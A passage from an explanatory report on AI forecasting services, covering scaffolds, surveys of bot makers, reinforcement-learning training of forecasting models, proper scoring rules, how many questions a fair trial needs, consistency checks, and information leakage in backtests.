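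Converting points into months of progress is also imprecise. By the same arithmetic, switching GPT-5.1 to high reasoning equalled more than seven months of progress, even though the model was no newer. OpenAI released o3 about seven months before GPT-5.1, so at 0.9 points a month their scores should have differed by about 6 points. In spring 2026 they differed by 3, although the intervals are wide enough that the true gap could have been 6.

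A service with a nine-month lead over an ordinary chatbot may keep that lead, because it can put newer models into its own scaffold. The chatbot will catch up only if scaffolds add less to newer models, perhaps because those models already search thoroughly and check their own work.

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the nine-month figure was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low. A later post there, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, put the best general model at about 20 points and the best scaffolded system at about 30, on a scale where GPT-4 scores zero. At 0.9 points a month, that gap would equal about eleven months of progress. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, warns that the figures are approximate and that some are guesses. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, which sells a scaffolded system, provided the scores for scaffolded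 systems.

Rewriting the prompt seems to matter much less than changing the model. Metaculus used an automated search to look for a better prompt for GPT-4.1, judging each version by how closely its forecasts matched the combined forecast of Metaculus's human users. In live use that fall, the new prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original.

### Two surveys of bot makers

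The comparison of top bots doesn't show which parts of a scaffold help. To find out, Metaculus asks bot makers what they did and compares the answers with their scores. Metaculus received 39 replies in fall 2025, 29 of them from prize winners. For spring 2026, Metaculus tested 33 features on 42 bots. The surveys agree on very little:

| Practice | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
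|---|---|---|
| More research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating explicit base rates | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Testing against the community prediction | −0.32 (winners only) | +0.17 |
| More development time | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The fall correlations are based on few bots. Among the winners, 7 of the top 15 capped their forecasts, compared with 4 of the other 14. If two of those seven had answered differently, the shares would have been almost equal. For base rates, the counts were 6 of 15 and 1 of 14, a larger difference that still involves only seven bots.

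The spring survey had a different problem, which was that it tested 33 features. Researchers commonly count a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Even if none of the 33 features had any effect, one or two would pass that test on average. Four passed: using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (+0.42), checking similar questions or markets (+0.34), scraping web pages (+0.33) and spending more time on development.

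Metaculus corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which estimates what share of the results that pass a given threshold are false alarms. A useless feature would have a 3.9% chance of doing as well as the weakest of the four. Among 33 useless features, about 1.3 (33 × 0.039) would do that well by luck, so roughly a third of the four are probably false alarms. For GPT-5.4 alone, the estimate was 24%. Metaculus required less than 5%, and no result met that standard.

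The practices may still be useful. Even a survey that tested a single feature would need about 190 bots to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. Capping protects against rare disastrous forecasts, so it may have no visible benefit in a season when few bots would have made one without it.

The correlations can also be misleading. In spring, bots that combined several forecasts tended to score lower (−0.19). Since averaging never makes a bot worse than its typical run, this must come from chance or from other differences between the bots. Bots that moved their forecasts further from 50% also tended to score lower (−0.30), although Metaculus had earlier found that doing this by a fitted amount improved bots' Brier scores. Perhaps newer models' forecasts are already further from 50%, or the bot makers moved them too far.

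The surveys are therefore more useful for suggesting experiments than for choosing between services. Tests that change one part of a system at a time, such as those by Murphy and by Alur and colleagues, are better evidence about the effects of search and averaging. The case for a strong model is firmer, because results from Metaculus's single-prompt bots also support it. In spring, the ten top-scoring survey respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts.

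### Training on what happened

As far as Mantic knows, developers of general models don't train them specifically to forecast. Reinforcement learning can train a model to do this without anyone writing examples of good reasoning. The model forecasts an event whose outcome the developer knows but the training data doesn't include, usually because the event happened after the data ends. A program scores the forecast and adjusts the model to make reasoning that led to good scores more likely.

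Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify, to forecast. Mantic used about 10,000 questions on whether an event would happen by a given date. Its research agents prepared a dossier for each question in advance, so the training affected only the forecasting step. In that step, the model sets out weighted scenarios for when the event might happen.

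For each question, the model made eight forecasts, and the reward was based on the Brier score. Suppose the forecasts range from 10% to 40% and the event doesn't happen. The 10% forecast has a better Brier score (0.01) than the 40% forecast (0.16), so training strengthens the reasoning behind 10% and weakens the reasoning behind 40%. If the true chance was 40%, this changes the model in the wrong direction, and it would happen on 60% of such questions. On the other 40%, the event would occur and training would favour the 40% forecast by a larger margin, so over enough questions training favours forecasts that match the true chance.

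Mantic also tried a logarithmic score, but training was less stable. The logarithmic penalty for a confident error has no limit, so one such error can change the model a great deal, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

Mantic tested the result on questions from Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, using the site's baseline score. For yes/no questions, if *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome, the score is:

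baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Training raised the average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the test. This gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, scored 22.3.

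Without the scaffold (Mantic's research and forecasting tools), training raised the model's score by only 3 points instead of 7, and the model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with the scaffold. In this test, the scaffold improved the score more than training did. Because it also made training more effective, a service's accuracy can't be divided neatly between the model and the scaffold.

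The 45.8 may be unreliable because the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. That period includes the months of the test, so the model could have learned relevant news from the questions. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide for developers, avoids this by training on earlier questions and testing on later ones.

### A trained model in an ensemble

Mantic also looked for the best combination of five forecasts from several models. The best one used two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which gave the trained model 40% of the weight. This ensemble beat every individual model.

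The trained model improved the ensemble partly because its errors differed from those of the other models. Gemini and GPT-5 gave similar forecasts, so combining them helped little, and Mantic could replace either with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing Grok 4 reduced accuracy the most, followed by removing the trained model. The ensemble had five places, so weights could change only in steps of 20 percentage points, which makes the 40% weight a coarse figure. In three-model ensembles with finer weights, the trained model's weight was 56% alongside Gemini and GPT-5, and 48% alongside Gemini and Grok.

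The weights seem to have come from the same questions that Mantic used to measure the ensemble's accuracy. If so, they partly reflect chance outcomes on those questions, and the ensemble would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. According to Metaculus, Mantic had not used this ensemble in live forecasting by May 2026.

### Making enough questions

Training needs thousands of resolved questions, and many existing ones are unsuitable. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that a model can get yes/no questions right half the time with bad reasoning, and training would then reinforce that reasoning. They instead had language models write questions with short answers that are hard to guess by chance, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025 (Yulia Svyrydenko).

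Their pipeline began with about 248,000 news articles and wrote three questions from each. Filters removed questions that the article didn't clearly settle and wording that gave away the answer, leaving 52,183 questions. When the researchers skipped the step that removed giveaways, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, also reports that training directly on the uncurated questions lowered performance.

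The model gives an answer and its probability *q* of being right. Its reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong, a version of the Brier score. On hard questions, this reward gives the model almost no reason to guess. If it honestly gives its best guess a 5% chance, the expected reward is:

0.05 × (1 − 0.95²) − 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0025

Answering "unknown" with a probability of zero earns 0, nearly as much as the guess. Chandak and colleagues therefore combined this reward with one for correct answers. If a correct answer earns an extra point, the expected reward for the guess rises to 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so the model still does best by stating its true confidence. Rewarding correct answers alone made the model's calibration worse.

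The result was OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On questions from May to August 2025, it matched much larger commercial models. According to Metaculus, another small model, Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B, had a Brier score of 0.179 on past Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for a general model about seven times its size.

### Training the research as well

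A model trained on fixed dossiers can learn to weigh evidence but not to look for it. *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in November 2026, describes an agent that learns both together. During training, the agent searches for evidence itself, runs code and submits a probability distribution, and training rewards the whole sequence based on the final score.

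The model's search tools have to return only material that was available when the question was asked. Mantic calculated that getting this material from outside providers would have taken about nine years because of their limits on requests, so it built its own archive, which includes every past version of every Wikipedia page.

Suitable questions were scarce too. Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi resolved about 848,000 numerical questions in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices and trivia. Mantic generated another 45,000 questions from the news.

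Mantic also had to make the agent's rewards less noisy. In one of its simulations, an overconfident forecast scored better than a perfectly calibrated one in 60% of cases, although the calibrated forecast scored much better on average. Mantic therefore based part of the reward on the actual outcome and part on a reference forecast from an ensemble of frontier models. This reduces the effect of luck, but it also pushes the agent's forecasts toward the ensemble's, even when the ensemble is wrong.

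Mantic started from Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the model has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time. On 200 numerical questions, the trained agent was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. The base model's knowledge ends on September 15, 2026, and all the questions concerned later events, so it couldn't have remembered the answers. The test didn't include yes/no questions, and Fable might have done better on a higher setting.

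The low cost matters most to a customer who wants forecasts in bulk. As a demonstration, Mantic forecast the 2027 revenue and earnings of every company in the S&P 500 with and without each of 50 possible events, which took 100,000 forecasts.

### The case for general models

Training doesn't always help. One bot maker spent $1,670 and about 35 hours fine-tuning OpenAI's o4-mini on 344 questions, then entered it in a small Metaculus tournament in fall 2025. On 26 yes/no questions, it averaged −0.7 baseline points, while an ordinary o4-mini with Metaculus's simple scaffold averaged 2.4. On nine numerical questions, the trained model scored 14.6 points and the ordinary one 9.3. The sample is tiny and the two bots had different scaffolds, so the training may not have caused the lower score on yes/no questions.

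Even after training, the model made an error when asked whether the community prediction on a point of US tax law would rise above 5.7%. It found legal analyses suggesting that the prediction ought to rise, and forecast 74%. But human forecasters had only days to notice those analyses and change their minds, and the prediction didn't rise above 5.7%.

Even successful training may give only a temporary advantage. Mantic's gain of 7.2 baseline points is equivalent to about 5 peer points, since both scores are logarithmic. If general models keep improving at Metaculus's rate of 0.9 points a month, they would make the same gain in five or six months without special training. Mantic's trained model had only matched the best of them, so it could soon fall behind.

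When a developer repeats the training on a newer model, old questions are much less useful because the model may already know the outcomes. For example, a generated question in Mantic's November post, about ships in the Persian Gulf at the end of June 2026, resolved before Inkling 2 Small's knowledge cutoff. A model that answers such a question from memory gets rewarded without learning to forecast. A service that trains its own model therefore needs a steady supply of new questions.

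A service that relies on a general model also has to keep its model current. Metaculus entered the same GPT-4o bot in three consecutive tournaments from mid-2024 to early 2025. The bot finished 4th, then 17th, then 44th, which was second to last.

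## Scoring forecasts and running a trial

Rankings of forecasting services go out of date as quickly as the models the services use, and they may be based on questions unlike a user's own. Users can instead test the services themselves. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to collect enough questions to tell skill from luck.

### Scores that reward honesty

The most obvious way to score a forecast is by the probability it gave to what happened, but this rewards forecasters for rounding every probability to 0% or 100%. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a forecast of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer, 17%, scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80.

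Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is proper. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

The other common proper rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome:

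log score = ln(*p*)

A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. Metaculus calculates what someone who believes that an event is 80% likely can expect from different answers, using its baseline score, a rescaled log score on which higher is better. Honesty also gives the best result under the Brier score, where lower is better:

| Answer given | Average baseline score | Average Brier score |
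|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 0.170 |
| 80% (honest) | 28 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 21 | 0.170 |
| 99% | −34 | 0.196 |

The 99% answer does so badly on the baseline score because it loses 564 points whenever the event doesn't happen.

The two rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme probabilities. The Brier score penalises an error of a given size equally anywhere on the scale, while the log score penalises it much more near 0% and 100%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for calling a 1% risk 2% is about fifteen times that for calling an even chance 51%. This makes the log score better for judging forecasts of rare events, but a single forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by limiting yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. In a private trial with a few dozen questions, the Brier score is safer because one bad miss can't dominate the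 total.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they believe only if their reward rises in step with their score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes World Cup forecasting contests in the mathematics department at the University of York. If only first place wins a prize, forecasters in second and third have a reason to gamble on the last few matches. To protect his lead near the end of the 2010 contest, MacKay made his remaining forecasts more cautious than his own calculations.

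### Splitting the Brier score

A bad Brier score can come from poor calibration, from not knowing which events are more likely, or simply from hard questions. To separate these causes, group the forecasts by their stated probability. Suppose that group *k* has *n*ₖ forecasts of *p*ₖ, that a share *f*ₖ of those events happened, and that a share *f* of all *N* events happened. Then:

Brier score = *f*(1 − *f*) + (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)²

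The uncertainty, *f*(1 − *f*), depends only on the questions. The sum with *p*ₖ in it is the calibration error. The last sum, the resolution, measures how well the forecaster sorted likely events from unlikely ones. It has a minus sign because higher resolution improves the score.

Here are ten invented forecasts, four of which came true:

| Forecast | Questions | Happened | Calibration error | Resolution |
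|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 4 × (0.10 − 0)² = 0.04 | 4 × (0 − 0.40)² = 0.64 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 × (0.50 − 0.50)² = 0 | 2 × (0.50 − 0.40)² = 0.02 |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 4 × (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.09 | 4 × (0.75 − 0.40)² = 0.49 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 0.13 | 1.15 |

The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Dividing the two totals by ten gives a calibration error of 0.013 and a resolution of 0.115, so the Brier score is 0.24 + 0.013 − 0.115 = 0.138.

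The split also shows the problem with always stating the base rate. Someone who answered 40% to all ten questions would have zero calibration error but also zero resolution, for a score of 0.24.

Small samples make these components misleading. Four events can't happen exactly 10% of the time, so even an ideal forecaster will appear slightly miscalibrated. With the groups in the table, an ideal forecaster would have a calibration error of 0.043 on average, more than three times the 0.013 measured here. These ten questions therefore give no sign that the forecaster is overconfident, even though only three of the four events given 90% happened.

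With enough questions, a developer can separate the errors that a statistical correction can fix from those it can't. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, which covers a tournament from the third quarter of 2024, shows both kinds in the bots of the time. Events that the bot team gave about a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time, an error that a statistical correction could fix. The team's forecasts also averaged only 21 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, compared with 36 points for the Pro Forecasters. Part of that gap arose because the bots were more cautious and stayed closer to 50%. But where the bots gave likely and unlikely events the same probability, no correction to the probabilities could separate them.

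### Comparing scores from different questions

Suppose one service advertises a Brier score of 0.06 and another advertises 0.18, each on its own questions. If only 5% of the events the first service forecast happened, answering 5% every time would have scored 0.0475, which is better than the service did. If half of the events the second service forecast happened, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the second service showed more skill than the first despite its worse score.

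Dividing each score by the uncertainty of its questions doesn't solve the problem. Being off by 10 percentage points on every question adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score on either set. That is 4% of the uncertainty on the second set and 21% on the first, so the same error would look five times as serious on the first set. MacKay concludes that scores from different tournaments can't be compared fairly.

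Metaculus has three scores that deal with this to different degrees, all based on the log score. In each formula, *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome. The baseline score compares a forecast with an even guess, and its general form for *m* options is:

baseline score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln(1/*m*)) / ln *m*

Beating an even guess takes little skill, since a constant forecast earned about 22 points in Mantic's test. Baseline scores also rise when questions are easy, so they can't be compared between question sets.

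The peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − average of the other forecasters' ln *p*)

If a forecaster says 70%, three others say 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens, the forecaster earns a peer score of about 12 points. Easy questions give nobody an advantage because everybody does well on them. But a bot's peer score falls when better bots enter, even if its own forecasts stay as good as before.

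The head-to-head score is the peer score with only two participants, A and B:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*p*_A / *p*_B)

A head-to-head score uses only questions that both forecasters answered, so it can give a very different ranking from a leaderboard. In September 2024, Metaculus found that one of its own bots was 40th on the bot leaderboard but first in head-to-head scores against the Pro Forecasters. The bot had given a 1% chance that a song called "Rockstar" would win a music award, and it lost 383 points when the song won. The Pro Forecasters hadn't been asked that question, so it didn't count in the head-to-head scores. Metaculus attributes such differences mostly to noise.

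### How many questions it takes

Metaculus' spring 2026 contest between Pro Forecasters and bots shows how large this noise is. Metaculus reports that the bot team's average head-to-head score over 99 questions was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval extends 3.62 points, or 1.98 standard errors, either side of the average, so the standard error is 1.82. Multiplying that by √99 gives the standard deviation of scores on single questions, about 18 points.

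To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average gap *d* at the usual 5% significance level, when single questions have a spread *s*, a test needs about this many independent questions:

*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If the true gap is 1.25 points, the test needs (2.8 × 18.15 / 1.25)², or about 1,700 questions. At 99 questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, that would take nearly six years, and the bots would have changed many times by then. With 99 questions, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more.

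Brier scores have the same problem. For events near 50%, the spread in the difference between two forecasters' scores is about equal to the typical difference between their forecasts. If one forecaster always states the true probability and another is always off by 10 percentage points, their scores differ by 0.01 on average, with a spread of about 0.1. Detecting that difference takes (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.01)², or 784 questions. If the second forecaster is off by 20 points, 196 questions are enough. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) applies this reasoning to forecasters who try to beat market prices. It calculates that if forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points, detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400. These figures are for a one-sided test, which needs somewhat fewer questions.

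Winning a small contest is weak evidence of skill. MacKay won the 2010 World Cup contest, which had 64 matches, by 0.002, and says he probably got lucky. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), David Aldous simulates tournaments and finds that 100 questions aren't enough to reveal differences in long-term accuracy. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compares nine forecasting agents on 1,430 past questions and still finds a significant difference in accuracy for only 22 of the 36 pairs. The agents ranked second to fifth were within 0.004 of one another.

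These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Metaculus once asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a certain strain of mpox. If the disease spread, many of the answers would be yes, and if it didn't, nearly all would be no. The 15 questions therefore reveal less about a forecaster's skill than 15 unrelated ones. For a group of *N* logically related questions, Metaculus proposed giving each this weight:

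weight = log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

A group of three then counts as 1.5 questions, and a group of 15 would count as 3.75. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the outcomes are related, so the formula is a reasonable guess, but the choice of weights can change rankings substantially. When Metaculus applied its weights partway through the 2024 tournament, one bot with more than 100 forecasts fell from 18th to 36th. Another rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three of its worst results were on questions about geomagnetic storms, which together now counted as 1.5 questions.

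### Testing a service on your own questions

Suppose that an importer is deciding whether to pay for forecasts about strikes, tariffs and suppliers. At $2 to $5 each, 40 questions would cost $80 to $200. A sound trial could go like this:

1. Write all 40 questions, with their criteria and deadlines, before running any of them. Choose them by a rule, such as every supplier contract due for renewal this quarter, and cover several unrelated subjects.
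2. Choose the scoring rule and the scoring date.
3. Record a forecast from whoever would otherwise make the judgment, along with any market price, before looking at the service's answer.
4. Run all the questions on the same day, and save every probability and rationale with its date.
5. On the scoring date, ask someone who hasn't seen the forecasts to settle the outcomes.
6. Score every question, including those that now seem badly chosen.

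Most of these steps prevent people from favouring one side, which they often do without noticing. An importer who picks questions after seeing the answers may leave out the odd-looking ones. Someone who sees the service's forecast of 30% before making their own will probably say something close to 30%. Metaculus points out that once results are known, people can usually find a scoring method that supports the conclusion they prefer, so the method has to be chosen beforehand.

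The importer should score the service's first answer to each question. If the importer reruns a question because the answer looks wrong and keeps the better-looking one, the trial measures the importer's judgment as well as the service's. Running every question three times and averaging the answers is fine, as long as the importer would pay for three runs in normal use.

In a trial, the question should omit the market price, even though FutureSearch recommends including it for ordinary use. A service that copied the price would get the market's score, which wouldn't measure its own skill. For questions that have a market price, the importer can then compare the service's accuracy with the employee's and the market's.

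The importer should wait for a question's deadline before scoring it, even if the event has already happened. "Will the supplier go bankrupt by December 31?" can resolve yes in any month but can't resolve no until the year ends. If the importer scores such questions in June, the only ones resolved will be those that resolved yes, and a forecaster who answered 95% to all of them will score very well. Metaculus has to correct for the same problem because its ordinary scores average a forecaster's predictions over the time a question is open. Its bot tournaments use spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at one fixed moment, and a private trial can use the same method.

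The final comparison should be made question by question, by subtracting the service's Brier score from the employee's. If the average difference over 40 questions is 0.03 in the service's favour and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.15, the standard error is 0.15/√40, or 0.024, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. The importer can't conclude that the service is better, and would need about 200 questions for a good chance of confirming an advantage of this size. The result doesn't show that the two are equal either, because the data are also compatible with a large advantage for the service. Metaculus gave a similar warning about its own spring result. But the service is unlikely to be worse than the employee by much more than 0.02, which may be all the importer needs to know if the employee spends half a day on each question.

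Forecasts of quantities can have a simpler test. Of 20 outcomes, about 16 should fall between the forecast 10th and 90th percentiles. Luck alone can easily produce anything from 13 to 19, but 12 or fewer would suggest that the ranges are too narrow, and all 20 that they are too wide.

### Checks that need no waiting

Some faults are visible before anything resolves, because forecasts of related questions have to fit together:

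| Check | What to ask | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same question twice | The probabilities match |
| Reword | The same criteria in different words | The probabilities match |
| Opposite | Will the strike happen by June 30? Will June 30 pass without a strike? | The probabilities add up to 100% |
| Nested dates | Will it happen by June 30? By December 31? | The later date has at least as high a probability |
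| Split range | Will the price be above $80? Above $100? Above $80 but not above $100? | The first equals the sum of the other two |

Each question needs its own run. FutureSearch's threshold format, for example, prevents probabilities from rising from one threshold to the next, so a user who entered nested levels in one request would get consistent probabilities even if the agents' underlying estimates were inconsistent. Reconciliation should also be turned off.

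The repeat check should come first because it shows how much of any later disagreement is noise. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the sum of the forecasts for a question and its opposite will have a standard deviation of about 14 points, even when the wording makes no difference. A single pair that adds up to 112% is therefore only weak evidence of bias. If ten pairs average 112%, noise is an unlikely explanation, and the system probably leans toward yes however the question is put. Repeats also show how much averaging several runs could improve the Brier score. Run-to-run noise adds half the average squared gap between two runs to the score, so a gap of 10 points on every question would add 0.005.

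Paleka and colleagues tested ten checks of this kind on language models from 2024. They measured each inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bettor can bet against both and profit whoever wins. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts *a* and *b*, the guaranteed profit is:

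−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

Forecasts of 50% for a question and 60% for its opposite total 110% instead of 100%. This gives an inconsistency score of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% total 90%, which is also 10 points off, but they score 0.057 because the same gap counts for more near 0% or 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed on 58% of opposite pairs and 56% of reworded pairs from forecasting sites.

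Reports differ on how consistent newer models' forecasts are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models handled nested and mutually exclusive markets correctly, and FutureSearch says that leading agents rarely fail the simple checks outright. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found large contradictions in forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. Its probabilities for a question and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the root-mean-square error was 22 points. It did better on nested questions, with an average violation of about 2 points. One possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues had the model research every question separately, as a user's separate runs would, so different search results could make the answers inconsistent. Squaring the errors also gives a few very bad pairs a lot of weight.

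### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. For example, answering 50% to every question passes the repeat, reword, opposite and nested-date checks. In practice, though, more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. On questions from forecasting sites, Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 or 0.85 between a model's overall inconsistency and its Brier score, depending on how they measured inconsistency. On questions generated from news articles, it was 0.49 or 0.66. Better models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, which could explain part of the correlation.

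Some checks were more informative than others. With the betting measure, the check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set of questions and −0.36 on the second, so it is a poor way to choose between services. The best was a check on conditional forecasts, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. For this check, the forecaster estimates the chance of one event, the chance of a second event if the first happens, and the chance of both. The third estimate should equal the product of the first two. For example, if a bill has a 50% chance of passing the lower house and a 60% chance of becoming law if it does, the chance that it does both should be 30%. Passing this check takes some understanding of how the events are connected, which may be why it tracks accuracy better.

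FutureSearch's reconciliation step checks forecasts against common sense as well as logic. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but they imply that if Russia invades another European country, it will almost certainly be Austria. FutureSearch measured the nine agents' consistency by how far reconciliation moved their forecasts. The most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed the least adjustment, an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, and the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the most, 2.04 points. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across the nine agents was 0.85. Consistency distinguished between the agents in 26 of the 36 pairs, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

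The result is promising, but it comes from only nine agents, some of which share a model. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. FutureSearch suggests using consistency to choose agents for questions decades away, which nobody can score in time to be useful, but its evidence comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months. Agents could share a mistaken view of the 2040s and still all be perfectly consistent.

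Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had adjusted for, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts contradict each other, since any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the pair is more accurate overall, but the first forecast, which was exactly right, is now too high.

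Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. They tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026:

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% |
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% |
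| Untrained model asked to fix the contradictions | +4.0% |

The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. The reasoning provided most of the trained model's advantage, probably because it shows which forecast has better evidence behind it. A user who gets a 40% chance of an event by June and a 30% chance of the same event by December can do something similar by hand. The user can compare the two rationales, find the fact or assumption on which they disagree, and check it, rather than average the two numbers.

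## Testing on questions that have already resolved

Hundreds of live questions can take months to resolve, so developers usually test a change, such as a new prompt, with a backtest, also called pastcasting. The system forecasts events whose outcomes are already known, while the developer withholds everything published after a chosen date. This produces thousands of scores the same day.

A backtest is fair only if the system can't see information from after the forecast date. Researchers call it leakage when some gets in. The system is then partly looking up the answer, so its score is too good.

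### How later information gets in

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of leakage from published tests. The first source is the model's own memory. Developers state a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but it is only approximate. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. It may have guessed, since newspapers had reported in October that a meeting was planned. A model's release date is a safer limit, but using it leaves far fewer questions to test on.

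Search engines also get dates wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September 2024. The search engine dated one result January 14, but the page mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

Other pages are correctly dated but have changed since publication. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date filter let through a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners kept adding launches through 2023. It also let through an unchanged 2016 article next to a sidebar reporting a December 2023 launch.

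The ranking of search results can leak information about later events, even if the pages haven't been edited since they were published. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got articles on US politics, because today's search engine associates that date with the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

Finally, hindsight can affect the choice of questions. Suppose a developer in 2025 backtests the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. A forecaster that knows the test is being run in 2025 can work this out without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' 2024 test set had resolved early in this way. Questions written from old news have a related problem, since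 nobody would have thought to ask them beforehand. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

### How much date filters miss

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often date filters fail. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, ran searches limited to dates before each question opened, and had a language model rate the roughly 100 pages found per question. With Google's filter, searches for 71% of questions returned at least one page with a major clue from after the cutoff, and searches for 41% returned a page that gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's figures were 81% and 55%.

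They then gave different sets of pages to gpt-oss-120b, whose training data ended before the questions opened:

| Pages supplied | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major clues or the answer | 0.108 |

All 93 questions in this experiment had a page that gave the answer, so the effect in the table is larger than it would be on an ordinary set of questions. If leaks helped only on the 41% of questions with such a page, the average gain would be about 0.055, which is still more than three times the gain that Metaculus's bots got from Platt scaling.

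### The 2024 claim of parity

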